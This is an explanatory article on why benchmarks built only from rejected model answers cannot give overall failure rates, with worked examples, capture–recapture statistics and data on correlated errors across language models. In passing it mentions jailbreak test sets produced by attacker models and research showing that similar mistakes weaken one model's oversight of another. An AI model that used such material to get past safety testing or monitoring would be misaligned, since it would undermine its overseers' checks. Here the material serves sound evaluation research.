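# Selection bias in failure-only benchmarks: why rejected answers alone cannot give a model's overall failure rate

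## What a failure-only benchmark records and what it leaves out

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or instructions (prompts) and a way of grading the answers. Most benchmarks aim to cover a subject, such as school mathematics or requests that a model ought to refuse. The builders of a failure-only benchmark instead keep a prompt only if a reviewer has rejected a model's answer to it. Developers like such benchmarks because an ordinary test no longer separates better models from worse ones once every new model scores 99%.

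A failure-only benchmark has selection bias, which arises when cases enter a sample for a reason connected with what someone wants to measure. A repair shop's logbook has the same defect. It is a good guide to what breaks on a make of car, but it can't show what share of those cars break down, since the ones that run well never come in.

### The procedure

In its simplest form the work goes like this:

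1. Someone writes a prompt, or picks one out of the logs of real conversations.
2. The builders send the prompt to one model and collect one answer. If they have several models to test, they may pick the model at random.
3. A reviewer, either a person or another model acting as grader, judges the answer acceptable (an *accepted answer*) or a failure (a *rejected answer*).
4. If the reviewer rejected the answer, the builders file the prompt. If not, they discard prompt and answer together.

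The *prompt pool* is all the prompts the builders tried, including those they discarded. For each prompt they kept, the file contains its text, the rejected answer and usually the name of the *source model*, the model whose rejected answer put the prompt into the benchmark.

A failure-only benchmark leaves out the answers the reviewer accepted. It often also leaves out the total number of prompts tried, overall or per model, which is the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. It also has no answers from models that did not get the prompt. If model A handles a prompt well and the builders discard it, nobody finds out whether model B would have failed on it.

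### A running example

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 prompts, three models, A, B and C, all fail on 60. Exactly one model fails on each of another 180, and none fails on the remaining 760.

| Number of prompts | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | fails | fails | fails |
| 30 | fails | correct | correct |
| 60 | correct | fails | correct |
| 90 | correct | correct | fails |
| 760 | correct | correct | correct |
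| **Failures in the whole pool** | **90 (9%)** | **120 (12%)** | **150 (15%)** |

The 240 prompts in the top four rows are the *failure-exposing prompts*, those on which at least one of the models considered fails.

Now the builders send each prompt to one of the three models, chosen at random with equal chances, so each model gets about a third of the pool. On average, A produces 30 rejected answers, B 40 and C 50. The builders therefore keep about 120 prompts and discard about 880. The chance that a given prompt ends up in the benchmark is its *selection probability*: 1 for the 60 prompts on which every model fails, one third for the 180 on which a single model fails, and 0 for the rest. The random assignment affects only whether those 180 are included, and it typically moves the total by about six prompts either way.

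For simplicity, the example assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake and that a model always answers the same prompt the same way, so model A either always fails on a given prompt or never does. Real models' answers vary. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports results for a model from the Qwen family on 5,694 prompts. With five answers per prompt, 771 prompts drew at least one unsafe answer. With 150 answers per prompt, 1,554 did. Of the 4,923 prompts that drew no unsafe answers in the five-answer run, 790 (16%) drew at least one in the longer run. The share of unsafe answers among all answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. The number of prompts on which a model "can fail" therefore depends heavily on the number of answers per prompt, but the failure rate per answer does not. For real models, "failure rate" here means the rate per answer.

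### Base rates and conditional rates

The *base failure rate* is the share of all prompts in a stated pool or population on which a model fails. It depends on both the model and the pool. Model A fails on 9% of these 1,000 prompts, for example, but its rate would be higher on a pool of harder ones. If F is the event that the model fails on a prompt drawn at random from the pool, the base failure rate is P(F).

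A *conditional failure rate* is the share of prompts on which a model fails among those that passed some selection, here an earlier rejection. Let S be the event that a prompt passed the selection. The conditional rate is P(F | S), read "the probability of F given S", and its definition is

P(F | S) = P(F and S) / P(S).

Dividing by P(S) gives the failure rate among the selected prompts only. Suppose a builder screens the whole pool with A alone and keeps the 90 prompts on which A fails. B fails on 60 of those 90. So P(F and S) is 0.06, P(S) is 0.09, and B's conditional failure rate is 0.06 / 0.09, or about 67%. B's base failure rate is still 12%. Both numbers are correct, but quoting the 67% without naming the selection would make B look more than five times as error-prone as it is.

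The size of the gap depends on how much the two models' failures overlap, and in the example they overlap a good deal. If A and B failed independently, B would fail on about 12% of A's rejects too, and the selection would not bias this particular estimate.

### Rejected answers, re-run prompts and panel filters

People speak of testing a model "on its failures" and can mean quite different things by it.

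The four steps produce a **file of rejected answers**. In the running example, it holds 120 answers, all of them failures. The failure rate inside the file would be 100% however good or bad the models were, so it gives no information about how often they fail.

Someone can also ask the kept prompts again, either of the source model or of a new one. Unlike the stored answers, which were all rejected, the new answers can be right or wrong. The share of wrong ones is the model's *re-run rate*. It measures how often the model fails given that an earlier answer to the same prompt was rejected, so it is a conditional failure rate.

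A **panel filter** keeps or drops a prompt according to how several models answered it. OpenAI used one when testing GPT-5.2 against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It started with an existing test set, StrongReject, and removed the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. A prompt can pass such a filter even if most of the panel handled it well. The filter needs an answer from every panel model on every candidate prompt, so before dropping any prompts, whoever runs it has the complete record needed to compute each model's base failure rate on the candidates. Sending each prompt to only one model doesn't produce that record.

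### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

Production Benchmarks is a set of conversations that OpenAI uses to test models for disallowed content such as hate, gore or illicit advice. The company publishes the scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company introduced the set because recent models did almost perfectly on the older standard one, which no longer showed small changes. OpenAI made the new set harder on purpose, with long conversations in several languages. At that point it described the conversations only as "representative of production data" and warned that scores would be lower than on the old set. A reader could easily have mistaken the error rates for rates in ordinary use.

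The later wording rules out that reading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the conversations as "challenging examples from production data". OpenAI explains that it built the evaluations around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and adds, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, keeps these statements word for word. It renames the main score from "not_unsafe" to "safe completion rate" and extends it to cover a model's actions as well as its text. Two October releases, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), still have a section headed "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts".

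The published scores are close to re-run rates, since each new model writes fresh answers to conversations that earlier models handled badly. But the condition for including a conversation is looser than in the running example. A response can fall short of ideal without breaking a content policy, and the score counts only policy breaches. This may partly explain the high scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores from 0.708 on gore to 0.987 on nonviolent illicit behavior, where 1 would mean no unsafe answers.

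OpenAI also estimates something much closer to a base failure rate, using a method it piloted for GPT-5.4 and used again for GPT-5.6 Sol. It took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labeled the results automatically. For Sol, it sampled uniformly from the text conversations of users who allow their data to be used to improve models, a defined population that is not quite all of ChatGPT. OpenAI forecast disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of cases on that traffic. On the sexual-content part of the Production Benchmarks, 5.2% of Sol's answers were unsafe, about seventy times the forecast rate. The grading may differ somewhat between the two, and automatic labels are unreliable for rare events, but neither is likely to explain so large a gap.

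Sol's unsafe share was slightly lower than GPT-5.5's on the hard conversations (5.2% versus 5.6%), a difference that could well be noise, but higher on simulated traffic (0.07% versus 0.05%). The simulated-traffic difference was one of only two to pass OpenAI's significance test, which was lenient because it used the 10% level and did not correct for the number of categories.

OpenAI gives similar warnings about other tests of GPT-6 Astra. It says the results for users under 18 should not be read as estimates of how often the behaviors occur in typical use, because the tests concentrate on difficult cases. Its fixed set of jailbreak prompts comes from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol on that set are expected and do not represent performance on real traffic.

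OpenAI goes beyond a warning in its fairness test and adjusts the result. The test checks whether answers differ in harmful ways between users with typically male and typically female names. It uses more than 600 prompts that drew high rates of bias from an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI describes these prompts as ten times harder than standard traffic and divides the result by ten before reporting it. This is the right kind of correction, but the factor of ten has to come from data outside those prompts. A factor that fits GPT-4o-mini may not fit GPT-5.4, because the prompts were selected using GPT-4o-mini's biased answers.

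### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, used a panel of models to select the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wanted to know how reliably models handle tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote new prompts and ran each one four times on each of five models (two Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5). A prompt became a "seed" only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. It also had to test a single skill, be simple to explain and easy for a person, and make a model's failure look absurd. The process yielded 321 seeds.

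Requiring only one mistake in 20 answers makes the filter easy to pass. If each answer to a prompt had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the prompt would pass 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Under the procedure in the running example, which uses one answer from one model, it would pass 5% of the time. The filter can therefore admit prompts that every model on the panel usually gets right, and the five best of the 18 models in the final evaluation do answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try.

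The team then wrote four variants of each seed, changing names, word order or layout, and kept a variant only if at least one model failed it, using a panel that had grown to seven models. They dropped six seeds for which they could not find four such variants, leaving 315 families of five prompts. The next cuts had purposes other than selecting for failure: the team dropped 64 families because fewer than three of four human solvers got the seed right, and 115 because an audit found problems such as ambiguity or a wrong reference answer. They then removed one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, choosing the one the audit had flagged or, if there was none, the one that models passed most often. This second rule tilts the set slightly further toward failure. The final exam has 544 prompts.

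Kelly and colleagues list this filtering as their first limitation. They write that the exam covers tasks selected to expose blind spots "rather than a uniform sample of everyday queries". In the exam's defense, they add that 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts. Those 16 models' own mistakes therefore did not determine which seeds and variants were included, although outputs from evaluated models did inform the audit and the choice of variant to drop. This defense is relevant to whether the exam is fair to the newer models, but it does not make the prompts more typical of everyday queries.

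To calculate a base failure rate, a reader would need to know how many candidate seeds the five models answered correctly all 20 times. The team's table of filtering steps omits this count because it starts with the 315 complete families, after both panels had finished. Even a rate over all the candidates would still describe prompts that the team wrote to make models fail.

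## Why rejected answers alone do not determine the overall failure rate

Without the size of the prompt pool, nobody can recover a model's base failure rate from a failure-only benchmark. The argument is short:

1. The file contains only rejected answers, each with its prompt and source model.
2. A prompt that every model answers correctly never produces a rejected answer (leaving aside reviewers who reject good answers by mistake). Builders can therefore add any number of such prompts to the pool without changing the file.
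3. Each added prompt makes the pool bigger and leaves the number of failures alone, so it lowers every model's base failure rate.
4. Pools with very different base failure rates can therefore produce the same file. A calculation that uses only the file gives the same result for all of them, and that result can be right for at most one of the rates.

The argument depends mostly on step 1, and it no longer applies if the builders also publish how many prompts they tried with each model.

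### Three pools, one file

In the running example, the builders try 1,000 prompts, and the three models fail on 9%, 12% and 15% of them. If the builders added 9,000 prompts that all three models answer correctly, they would still end up with about 120 rejected answers, but the base failure rates would fall to 0.9%, 1.2% and 1.5%.

If the builders draw a model separately for each prompt, the match goes beyond the averages. The pool of 1,000 has exactly the same probability of producing any given file as the pool of 10,000.

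The failure rates can also be much higher than in the running example. In a pool of only 150 prompts, C could fail on all of them, B on 120 and A on 90. The failures overlap more than before, but each model still gets a third of the prompts on which it fails, so the expected counts stay the same.

| | Pool of 150 | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A fails on | 90 (60%) | 90 (9%) | 90 (0.9%) |
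| Model B fails on | 120 (80%) | 120 (12%) | 120 (1.2%) |
| Model C fails on | 150 (100%) | 150 (15%) | 150 (1.5%) |
| Expected rejected answers (A, B, C) | 30, 40, 50 | 30, 40, 50 | 30, 40, 50 |

The file is therefore consistent with any failure rate for model C above zero, up to and including 100%. The rate cannot be zero because C produced some rejected answers.

Collecting more failures doesn't narrow the range of possible failure rates. If every number in the table were a hundred times larger, the file would have 12,000 rejected answers, but the range would be the same. Reading the prompts kept in the file doesn't narrow it either. They may look like everyday requests, which would be a reason to worry about the failures, but a reader still can't tell how many similar requests the models handled well.

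### What random assignment adds

Doctors know this problem from case series, studies of patients chosen because they all had a certain outcome, such as a complication after surgery. According to *Clarifying the distinction between case series and cohort studies in systematic reviews*, a case series can't be used to calculate absolute risk (how common the complication is) or relative effects (whether it is more common after one operation than after another).

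The file in the running example is slightly better than that, because the builders gave every model the same chance of receiving each prompt. Let N be the size of the pool and p_A the base failure rate of model A. Then

expected rejected answers from A = N × 1/3 × p_A,

and the same formula holds for B and C with their own rates. The factor N/3 is unknown, but it is the same for all three models and cancels when someone divides one count by another. Expected counts of 30, 40 and 50 therefore mean that the base failure rates stand in the ratio 3:4:5. That is true of all three pools in the table.

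A reader can therefore tell that C fails five thirds as often as A on this pool, but not whether the gap between their failure rates is 40 percentage points, 6 points or 0.6 points. Someone choosing a model would probably care more about the size of that gap than about the ratio.

Ecologists have the same problem when their records show where people saw a species but not where people looked and didn't find it. Fithian and Hastie's *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* explains why such records allow estimates of relative quantities only.

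Even the ratio is imprecise in a file this small. A's expected count is 0.6 times C's, but because of the random assignment, the observed ratio would usually fall between about 0.4 and 0.9. This sampling error, unlike the uncertainty about the level, shrinks as the file grows.

The ratio also depends on how many prompts each model received, which can't be determined from the rejected answers alone. If the builders had sent 600 of the 1,000 prompts to A and 200 each to B and C, they would have expected 54 rejected answers from A, 24 from B and 30 from C. Anyone who assumed that each model received the same number of prompts would have concluded that A had the highest failure rate, when it had the lowest.

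### Quotas remove the ratio too

Some builders keep trying prompts on each model until they have a set number of failures from it, instead of working through a fixed pool. Suppose the builders in the running example want 30 rejected answers per model. On average, they would need about 333 prompts for A, 250 for B and 200 for C. The file would then hold 30 rejected answers from each model, whatever the failure rates. Only the number of tries would show which model fails more often, and the file doesn't include it.

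In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) built a bias benchmark called CAB, roughly as follows. One model writes a question that mentions the user's sex, race or religion. A target model answers several versions of the question, which differ only in that detail, three times each, and a judge model scores how biased the answers are. The process saves questions that score above a threshold and uses them as starting points for new ones. Staab and colleagues aimed for 50 saved questions per attribute from each target model, with a limit of 20 rounds.

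The number of questions the search saved is therefore similar for the three attributes, while the number it went through is not:

| Attribute | Questions tried | Questions saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | about 5,126 | 266 | 5.2% |
| Religion | about 8,140 | 247 | 3.0% |
| Race | about 11,521 | 223 | 1.9% |

Bias related to race was harder to find than bias related to sex. The search needed more than twice as many tries for race and still saved fewer questions. The number of saved questions alone would make the two seem almost equally easy to find. The last column isn't a base failure rate, because the search deliberately moves toward questions that draw biased answers and the counts pool all the target models.

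Differences between target models are harder to see from the failures alone. Staab and colleagues report that some models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, had "much lower base rates of bias" and hit the 20-round limit before reaching 50 questions. They then used Qwen-2.5-7B to fill the remaining places, mostly for race. Counting questions by source model would make Qwen look worse because it was the substitute. Staab and colleagues could tell that GPT-4.1-mini was less biased because they had observed the search.

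The researchers had good reasons for this design. They wanted a shared set of questions for comparing nine other models, and a quota stops one badly biased source model from supplying most of the set. They also point out that many of the unsaved questions were good and relevant but didn't draw a biased answer. They leave to future work how those questions relate to a model's overall bias.

### Reports of drug side effects

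The US Food and Drug Administration probably runs one of the largest failure-only collections. Patients, doctors and manufacturers report bad reactions to products, but nobody files a report when a pill works and causes no trouble. When the agency began merging its databases into a single Adverse Event Monitoring System in 2026, it said it received about 6 million reports a year.

FDA tells visitors to its adverse event monitoring system that rates of occurrence "cannot be established with reports." *FDA Launching Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System*, an article by the law firm Reed Smith, reproduces the longer disclaimer that users must accept before they see any data. According to the disclaimer, the true incidence cannot be determined because people may not report every event and the system has no information about how often people use each drug.

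The disclaimer also rules out using the reports alone to compare event rates between products. Drug reports are less suited to this comparison than the file in the running example, because patients aren't divided equally among drugs. If 10 million people take one drug and 500 report a reaction, while 10,000 people take another and 50 report one, the first drug has ten times as many reports but one-hundredth the rate of reported reactions. Some drug reactions also go unreported, a problem the idealized benchmark avoids because its builders file every rejected answer.

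According to the FDA, the reports are useful for spotting patterns that might point to a previously unknown risk. The agency then needs other data to find out how large the risk is.

Public databases of AI incidents have both weaknesses. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that they tend to capture events that get the most attention. The paper calls for measuring how often a system fails with test data that has known error rates, or with monitoring logs that include failures someone caught before they did harm.

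### Can a statistical model fill in the missing answers?

With one answer per prompt, statisticians have almost no information for estimating the number of discarded prompts. They have two unknowns, the number of prompts tried and the share of answers rejected, but only one count, the 120 rejected answers. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that fitting both unknowns to a single count always gives a best fit in which nothing is missing. For the benchmark, that would mean that the builders tried 120 prompts and the models failed on every one.

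The hope looks more reasonable if the builders try each prompt twice. Suppose they use one model, collect two answers to each prompt, and keep the prompt if the reviewer rejects at least one. They end up with 180 prompts that failed once and 10 that failed twice. If every prompt has the same chance p of failing on each try, and the two tries are independent, then in a pool of N prompts

- N × 2p(1 − p) prompts should fail exactly once, and
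- N × p² should fail twice.

Dividing the second by the first gives p / (2(1 − p)) = 10/180, so p is 0.1. Since N × 0.01 = 10, the pool had 1,000 prompts, and the model got 810 of them right both times. The builders seem to have recovered the 10% failure rate without keeping any of those 810.

But if we add 9,000 prompts on which the model never fails, the file stays the same, with 180 prompts that have one rejected answer and 10 that have two. The 200 rejected answers now come out of 20,000 answers instead of 2,000, so the failure rate is 1%. The 10% estimate depended on the assumption that the model is equally likely to fail on every prompt, which we can't confirm from the file.

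For real models the assumption is badly wrong. The Qwen model described earlier gave unsafe answers 7.5% of the time. If every prompt had the same 7.5% chance of producing one, about 1,840 of the 5,694 prompts would have done so within five tries, but only 771 did. After 150 tries, practically every prompt should have produced at least one unsafe answer, yet 73% never had. Having a large group of prompts on which the model fails very rarely or never makes the calculation invalid.

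#### The same problem in counting animals

The calculation is a version of capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. They trap some animals, mark and release them, trap again, and estimate the total from how often they catch the same animal more than once. Here, a prompt corresponds to an animal and a rejected answer to a capture.

Link (2004) shows in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* that when some animals are harder to catch than others, capture counts don't determine the size of the population unless the analyst adds assumptions that the data can't test. The clearest example is a population in which some animals never enter a trap. Link writes that ecologists often dismiss this problem by saying they are estimating only the observable part of the population. Someone estimating a failure rate can't do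 the same, because prompts that never fail belong in the denominator.

The method would still fail without such prompts. Link constructs two populations with six rounds of trapping in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once. The chance of capture per round varies smoothly between about 1% and 76% in the first population and takes only three values in the second. Both produce exactly the same pattern of captures, but for every 100 animals caught, the first population has 22 that were never caught and the second has 15.

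A second example uses five rounds and two standard curves for how the chance of capture varies. The two curves produce such similar capture patterns that distinguishing them would take an enormous sample, yet one implies 83 unseen animals per 100 caught and the other implies 156. If the animals were prompts and the captures were rejected answers, the failure rates would be about 25% and 18%.

Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of capture is above some threshold. For a benchmark, that could be the number of prompts on which a model fails at least one time in twenty. This number could help someone plan repairs, but it isn't a failure rate because it leaves out the prompts below the threshold.

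#### A ceiling but no floor

Link also wrote, in a later reply, that without strong assumptions the capture counts reveal "essentially nothing" about the animals nobody caught. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, considers this too pessimistic. The counts give a lower bound on the number of uncaught animals, but no upper bound.

With two tries per prompt the lower bound is easy to derive. Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the expected numbers of prompts that fail zero times, once and twice, and let the failure chance p vary from prompt to prompt in any way at all. Writing E for the average over prompts,

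f₀ = N × E[(1 − p)²], f₁ = 2N × E[p(1 − p)], f₂ = N × E[p²].

A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, says that E[(1 − p)²] × E[p²] is at least as large as E[p(1 − p)]². It follows that

f₀ ≥ f₁² / (4f₂) = 180² / 40 = 810.

So at least 810 prompts never failed, which means the pool had at least 1,000 prompts and the failure rate is at most 10%. The equal-chance assumption had produced the highest rate that fits the file, which is a good reason to distrust that rate as a best guess. The upper limit is also a very uncertain estimate here, because it depends heavily on the 10 prompts that failed twice. With one answer per prompt, there are no double failures and the upper limit returns to 100%.

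Only outside knowledge can set a lower bound on the failure rate. Mao gives the example of a study that observes 20,000 injection drug users in Los Angeles, where the true number can't exceed the city's population. In the same way, builders who lost their records but are sure they never tried more than 5,000 prompts could say that the failure rate was at least 200 in 10,000 answers, or 2%. The range from 2% to 10% is wide, but it reflects what they know.

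Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion for their own field, which includes estimating how many civilians died in wars. They write that researchers should not estimate an unseen total unless they can use what they know about the particular data to justify an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the observed ones. Every such estimate needs an assumption of this kind. Two models can fit the observed data identically and give totals that differ by any amount, so a good fit doesn't justify either total. Someone who wants to calculate a failure rate from a failure-only benchmark would likewise need a reason from outside the file to believe something specific about the prompts that never failed, which would probably require counting them.

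### Hedging in wrong answers

Without the correct answers, we also can't tell whether a feature common among the failures is a warning sign of failure. Even if many wrong answers contain some phrase or habit, correct answers may contain it just as often.

Kelly and colleagues found such a feature when they analyzed the mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*. There were 1,492 pairs of model and prompt with at least one wrong answer, and they had Claude Fable 5.2 check one wrong answer from each pair for hedging, which meant expressing doubt or offering alternatives. It found hedging in 39% of the cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, found less hedging but ranked the companies in the same order (26%, 10% and 6%).

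A user would like to know whether to distrust a hedged answer, and 39% doesn't settle that. It is the share of wrong answers that hedge. The user needs the share of hedged answers that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model hedges when it is right. Take a hypothetical model that gives 1,000 answers, of which 70 are wrong, and hedges in 39% of the wrong ones, or about 27:

| Hedging among the 930 correct answers | Hedged answers in total | Share of hedged answers that are wrong |
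|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 74 | 37% |
| 39% | 390 | 7% |
| 60% | about 585 | 5% |

In the first row, a hedged answer is much more likely than average to be wrong. In the second, it is exactly as likely to be wrong as the average answer, at 7%. In the third, it is slightly less likely than average to be wrong, perhaps because the model is generally careful and makes its mistakes when it is overconfident. All three rows are consistent with the 39% figure.

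Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether hedging is more common when a model is wrong, because they did not label correct responses. For the same reason, the gap between the companies could come from Anthropic's models hedging more in all their answers, right or wrong. Unlike the builders of a failure-only benchmark, the team still had the correct answers, almost 53,000 of them from its 18 models in the same evaluation. Labeling even a sample of these for hedging would have shown how often the models hedge when they are right.

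## What is lost when the one model asked answers correctly

Each model would produce its own outcome on a given prompt, but benchmark builders who send the prompt to one model see only that model's outcome.

A complete record would be a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab published a table like this in *Fantastic Bugs*, a dataset for finding faulty benchmark questions. It covers 180 models and 21,905 questions, with each cell marked correct, incorrect or unobserved. Sending each question to one random model would fill one cell in every 180.

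### The chance of keeping a prompt

Suppose the builders choose among K models with equal chances, and m of those models fail on a given prompt. The builders keep the prompt only if they happen to pick one of the m, so

selection probability = m / K.

In the running example, the builders therefore keep only about 60 of the 180 prompts on which exactly one model fails. They lose the other 120, which is half of the 240 prompts that expose a failure. Model A alone would have failed on about 20 of the lost prompts, B alone on 40 and C alone on 60.

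The builders discard 880 prompts in total. Those 120 are 13.6% of them, so about one discarded prompt in seven would have exposed a failure in a model that the builders did not try it on.

If the builders don't divide the prompts equally among the models, a prompt's selection probability is the combined share of prompts assigned to the models that fail on it. When A gets 60% of the prompts and B and C get 20% each, a prompt that only A fails on has a 60% chance of being selected, and one that only C fails on has a 20% chance.

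Real models' answers vary, so an average has to replace m. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the models' chances of failing on the prompt, the prompt's selection probability is (p₁ + … + p_K) / K. *Humanity's First Exam* has a prompt that 18 models each answered six times. Of the 108 answers, 78 were failures, so one answer from one random model would have failed about 72% of the time. Counting models instead would give a selection probability of 15/18, or 83%, because 15 of the 18 models failed on the prompt.

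### Shared failures take up too much of the benchmark

The builders lose only prompts that some models fail on and others don't. In the running example, all three models fail on 25% of the failure-exposing prompts (60 of 240), but on 50% of the prompts the builders keep (60 of 120). Someone who studied only the kept prompts would think the models share far more weaknesses than they do. On average, 1.5 of the three models fail on a failure-exposing prompt, compared with 2 on a kept one.

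The same effect occurs when universities ask students how big their classes are. A lecture course with 300 students is counted 300 times and a seminar with 10 students only 10 times, so the average answer is much higher than the average class size.

Adding models makes the imbalance worse. With ten models, a prompt on which only one fails has a 10% chance of entering the benchmark, while a prompt on which all ten fail is certain to enter. A developer looking for weaknesses peculiar to its own model will therefore find few of them in a benchmark built with many models. Weighting the kept prompts can correct the imbalance, but only if the builders know how many models fail on each one, which requires testing those prompts on the other models.

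Data from Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, show how large the effect can be. Chen gave a pool of models 79 graduate-level science questions without answer options and had five other models grade the answers. Every model failed on 10 of the questions. The average accuracy was 51%, so builders who sent each question to one random model and kept only the failures would have kept about 39. The 10 questions that every model failed would have made up about 26% of that benchmark, compared with 12.7% of the original set.

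### How the loss depends on overlap

The number of prompts the builders can expect to keep depends only on the models' average failure rate. In the running example, the models' failure rates are 9%, 12% and 15%, which average 12%, so the builders can expect to keep 12% of the pool. This would still be true if each model failed just as often but on different prompts. The number of failure-exposing prompts, however, depends heavily on whether the models fail on the same ones.

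Let d be the share of the pool on which at least one model fails, and p̄ the average failure rate. The builders keep a share p̄ of the pool and discard 1 − p̄, so the chance that a discarded prompt would have exposed another model is

(d − p̄) / (1 − p̄).

Take ten models that each fail on 5% of a pool of 1,000 prompts. The builders keep about 50 prompts in every case, but they lose very different numbers:

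| How the ten models' failures overlap | Failure-exposing prompts | Lost prompts | Share of the 950 discarded prompts on which another model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail on the same prompts | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Each fails independently | 401 | 351 | 37% |
| No two fail on the same prompt | 500 | 450 | 47% |

In the middle row, after one model answers correctly, each of the nine others has a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that all nine are right is 0.95⁹, or 63%.

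For two models, a single number is enough to describe the overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both fail as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The first term is the overlap that independent failures would produce, and the second is what correlation adds. If both models have the same failure rate p, a little algebra shows that a prompt discarded after one model's correct answer would have exposed the other with probability p(1 − ρ). When Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models judge whether claims were true, the correlation between their errors on false claims averaged about 0.25. At a failure rate of 5%, that would bring the chance down from 5% to 3.75%.

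With three or more models, knowing the correlation for every pair is no longer enough. Chen proves this for the share of prompts on which all the models fail, and the same goes for the share on which at least one does. Suppose we rearrange the failures in the running example so that

- all three models fail on 30 prompts,
- each of the three pairs fails together on another 30,
- B alone fails on 30 and C alone on 60.

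The models still fail on 9%, 12% and 15% of the pool, and every pair still shares 60 failures. But the number of failure-exposing prompts drops from 240 to 210, and the builders lose 90 of them instead of 120.

Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). Chen also fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between all pairs of models, and it predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems. Seventeen problems is a small number to base a rate on, but Chen found a similar excess on a harder set of mathematics problems and in programming. Nearly every model seems to get some of the same problems wrong, and benchmark builders who ask one model per prompt will catch almost all of these problems.

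### How far real models' failures overlap

The best-known evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed individual answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time on the second, against 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

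The builders need to know how often two models fail on the same prompt, which is slightly different from what these percentages measure. If both models fail, asking either one is enough to keep the prompt, whether or not their wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) defines *joint failure* as the chance that both models are wrong given that at least one is, and *error agreement* as the chance that they give the same wrong answer given that both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' 60% measures error agreement.

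Their appendix also allows a rough estimate of joint failure. A typical pair of models from different companies on the first leaderboard gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. That figure is joint failure multiplied by error agreement, so dividing it by the 60% error agreement puts joint failure at about 40%. Models A and B in the running example happen to have the same value, with 60 shared failures among the 150 prompts on which at least one of them fails. Joint failure varies between pairs, though, because models that are wrong more often will share more failures by chance alone.

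*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions, which makes them look alike even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with models from other developers in its group, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They see this as a danger when one model is used to check another. It slightly helps builders who ask one model per prompt, because they lose fewer prompts at a given failure rate.

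Results for two recent models are consistent with this. In one test from the benchmark *FinGREAT* (2026), 44 models classify the same 483 financial passages. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 passages wrong, including 27 that both got wrong. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to share only two or three. Builders who asked one of these two models, chosen at random, about each passage and kept only the passages it got wrong would keep about 35 of the 43 that at least one model gets wrong. Of the roughly 448 passages they discarded, the other model would have gotten only about 8 wrong. Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous passages rather than the models.

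Even so, only two of the 483 passages produced errors from all 44 models. Two leading models can therefore share many failures even when almost none are common to every model. The question format also affects how many failures are shared. When Chen added answer options to the 79 science questions, the number that every model got wrong fell from 10 to zero. In a large pool, some model will usually pick the right option, if only by guessing.

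#### A worked example with real data

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports enough detail to repeat the whole calculation on real models. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average model was wrong on 32.5% of the items. There were 290 items that no model got wrong and 51 that all nine got wrong.

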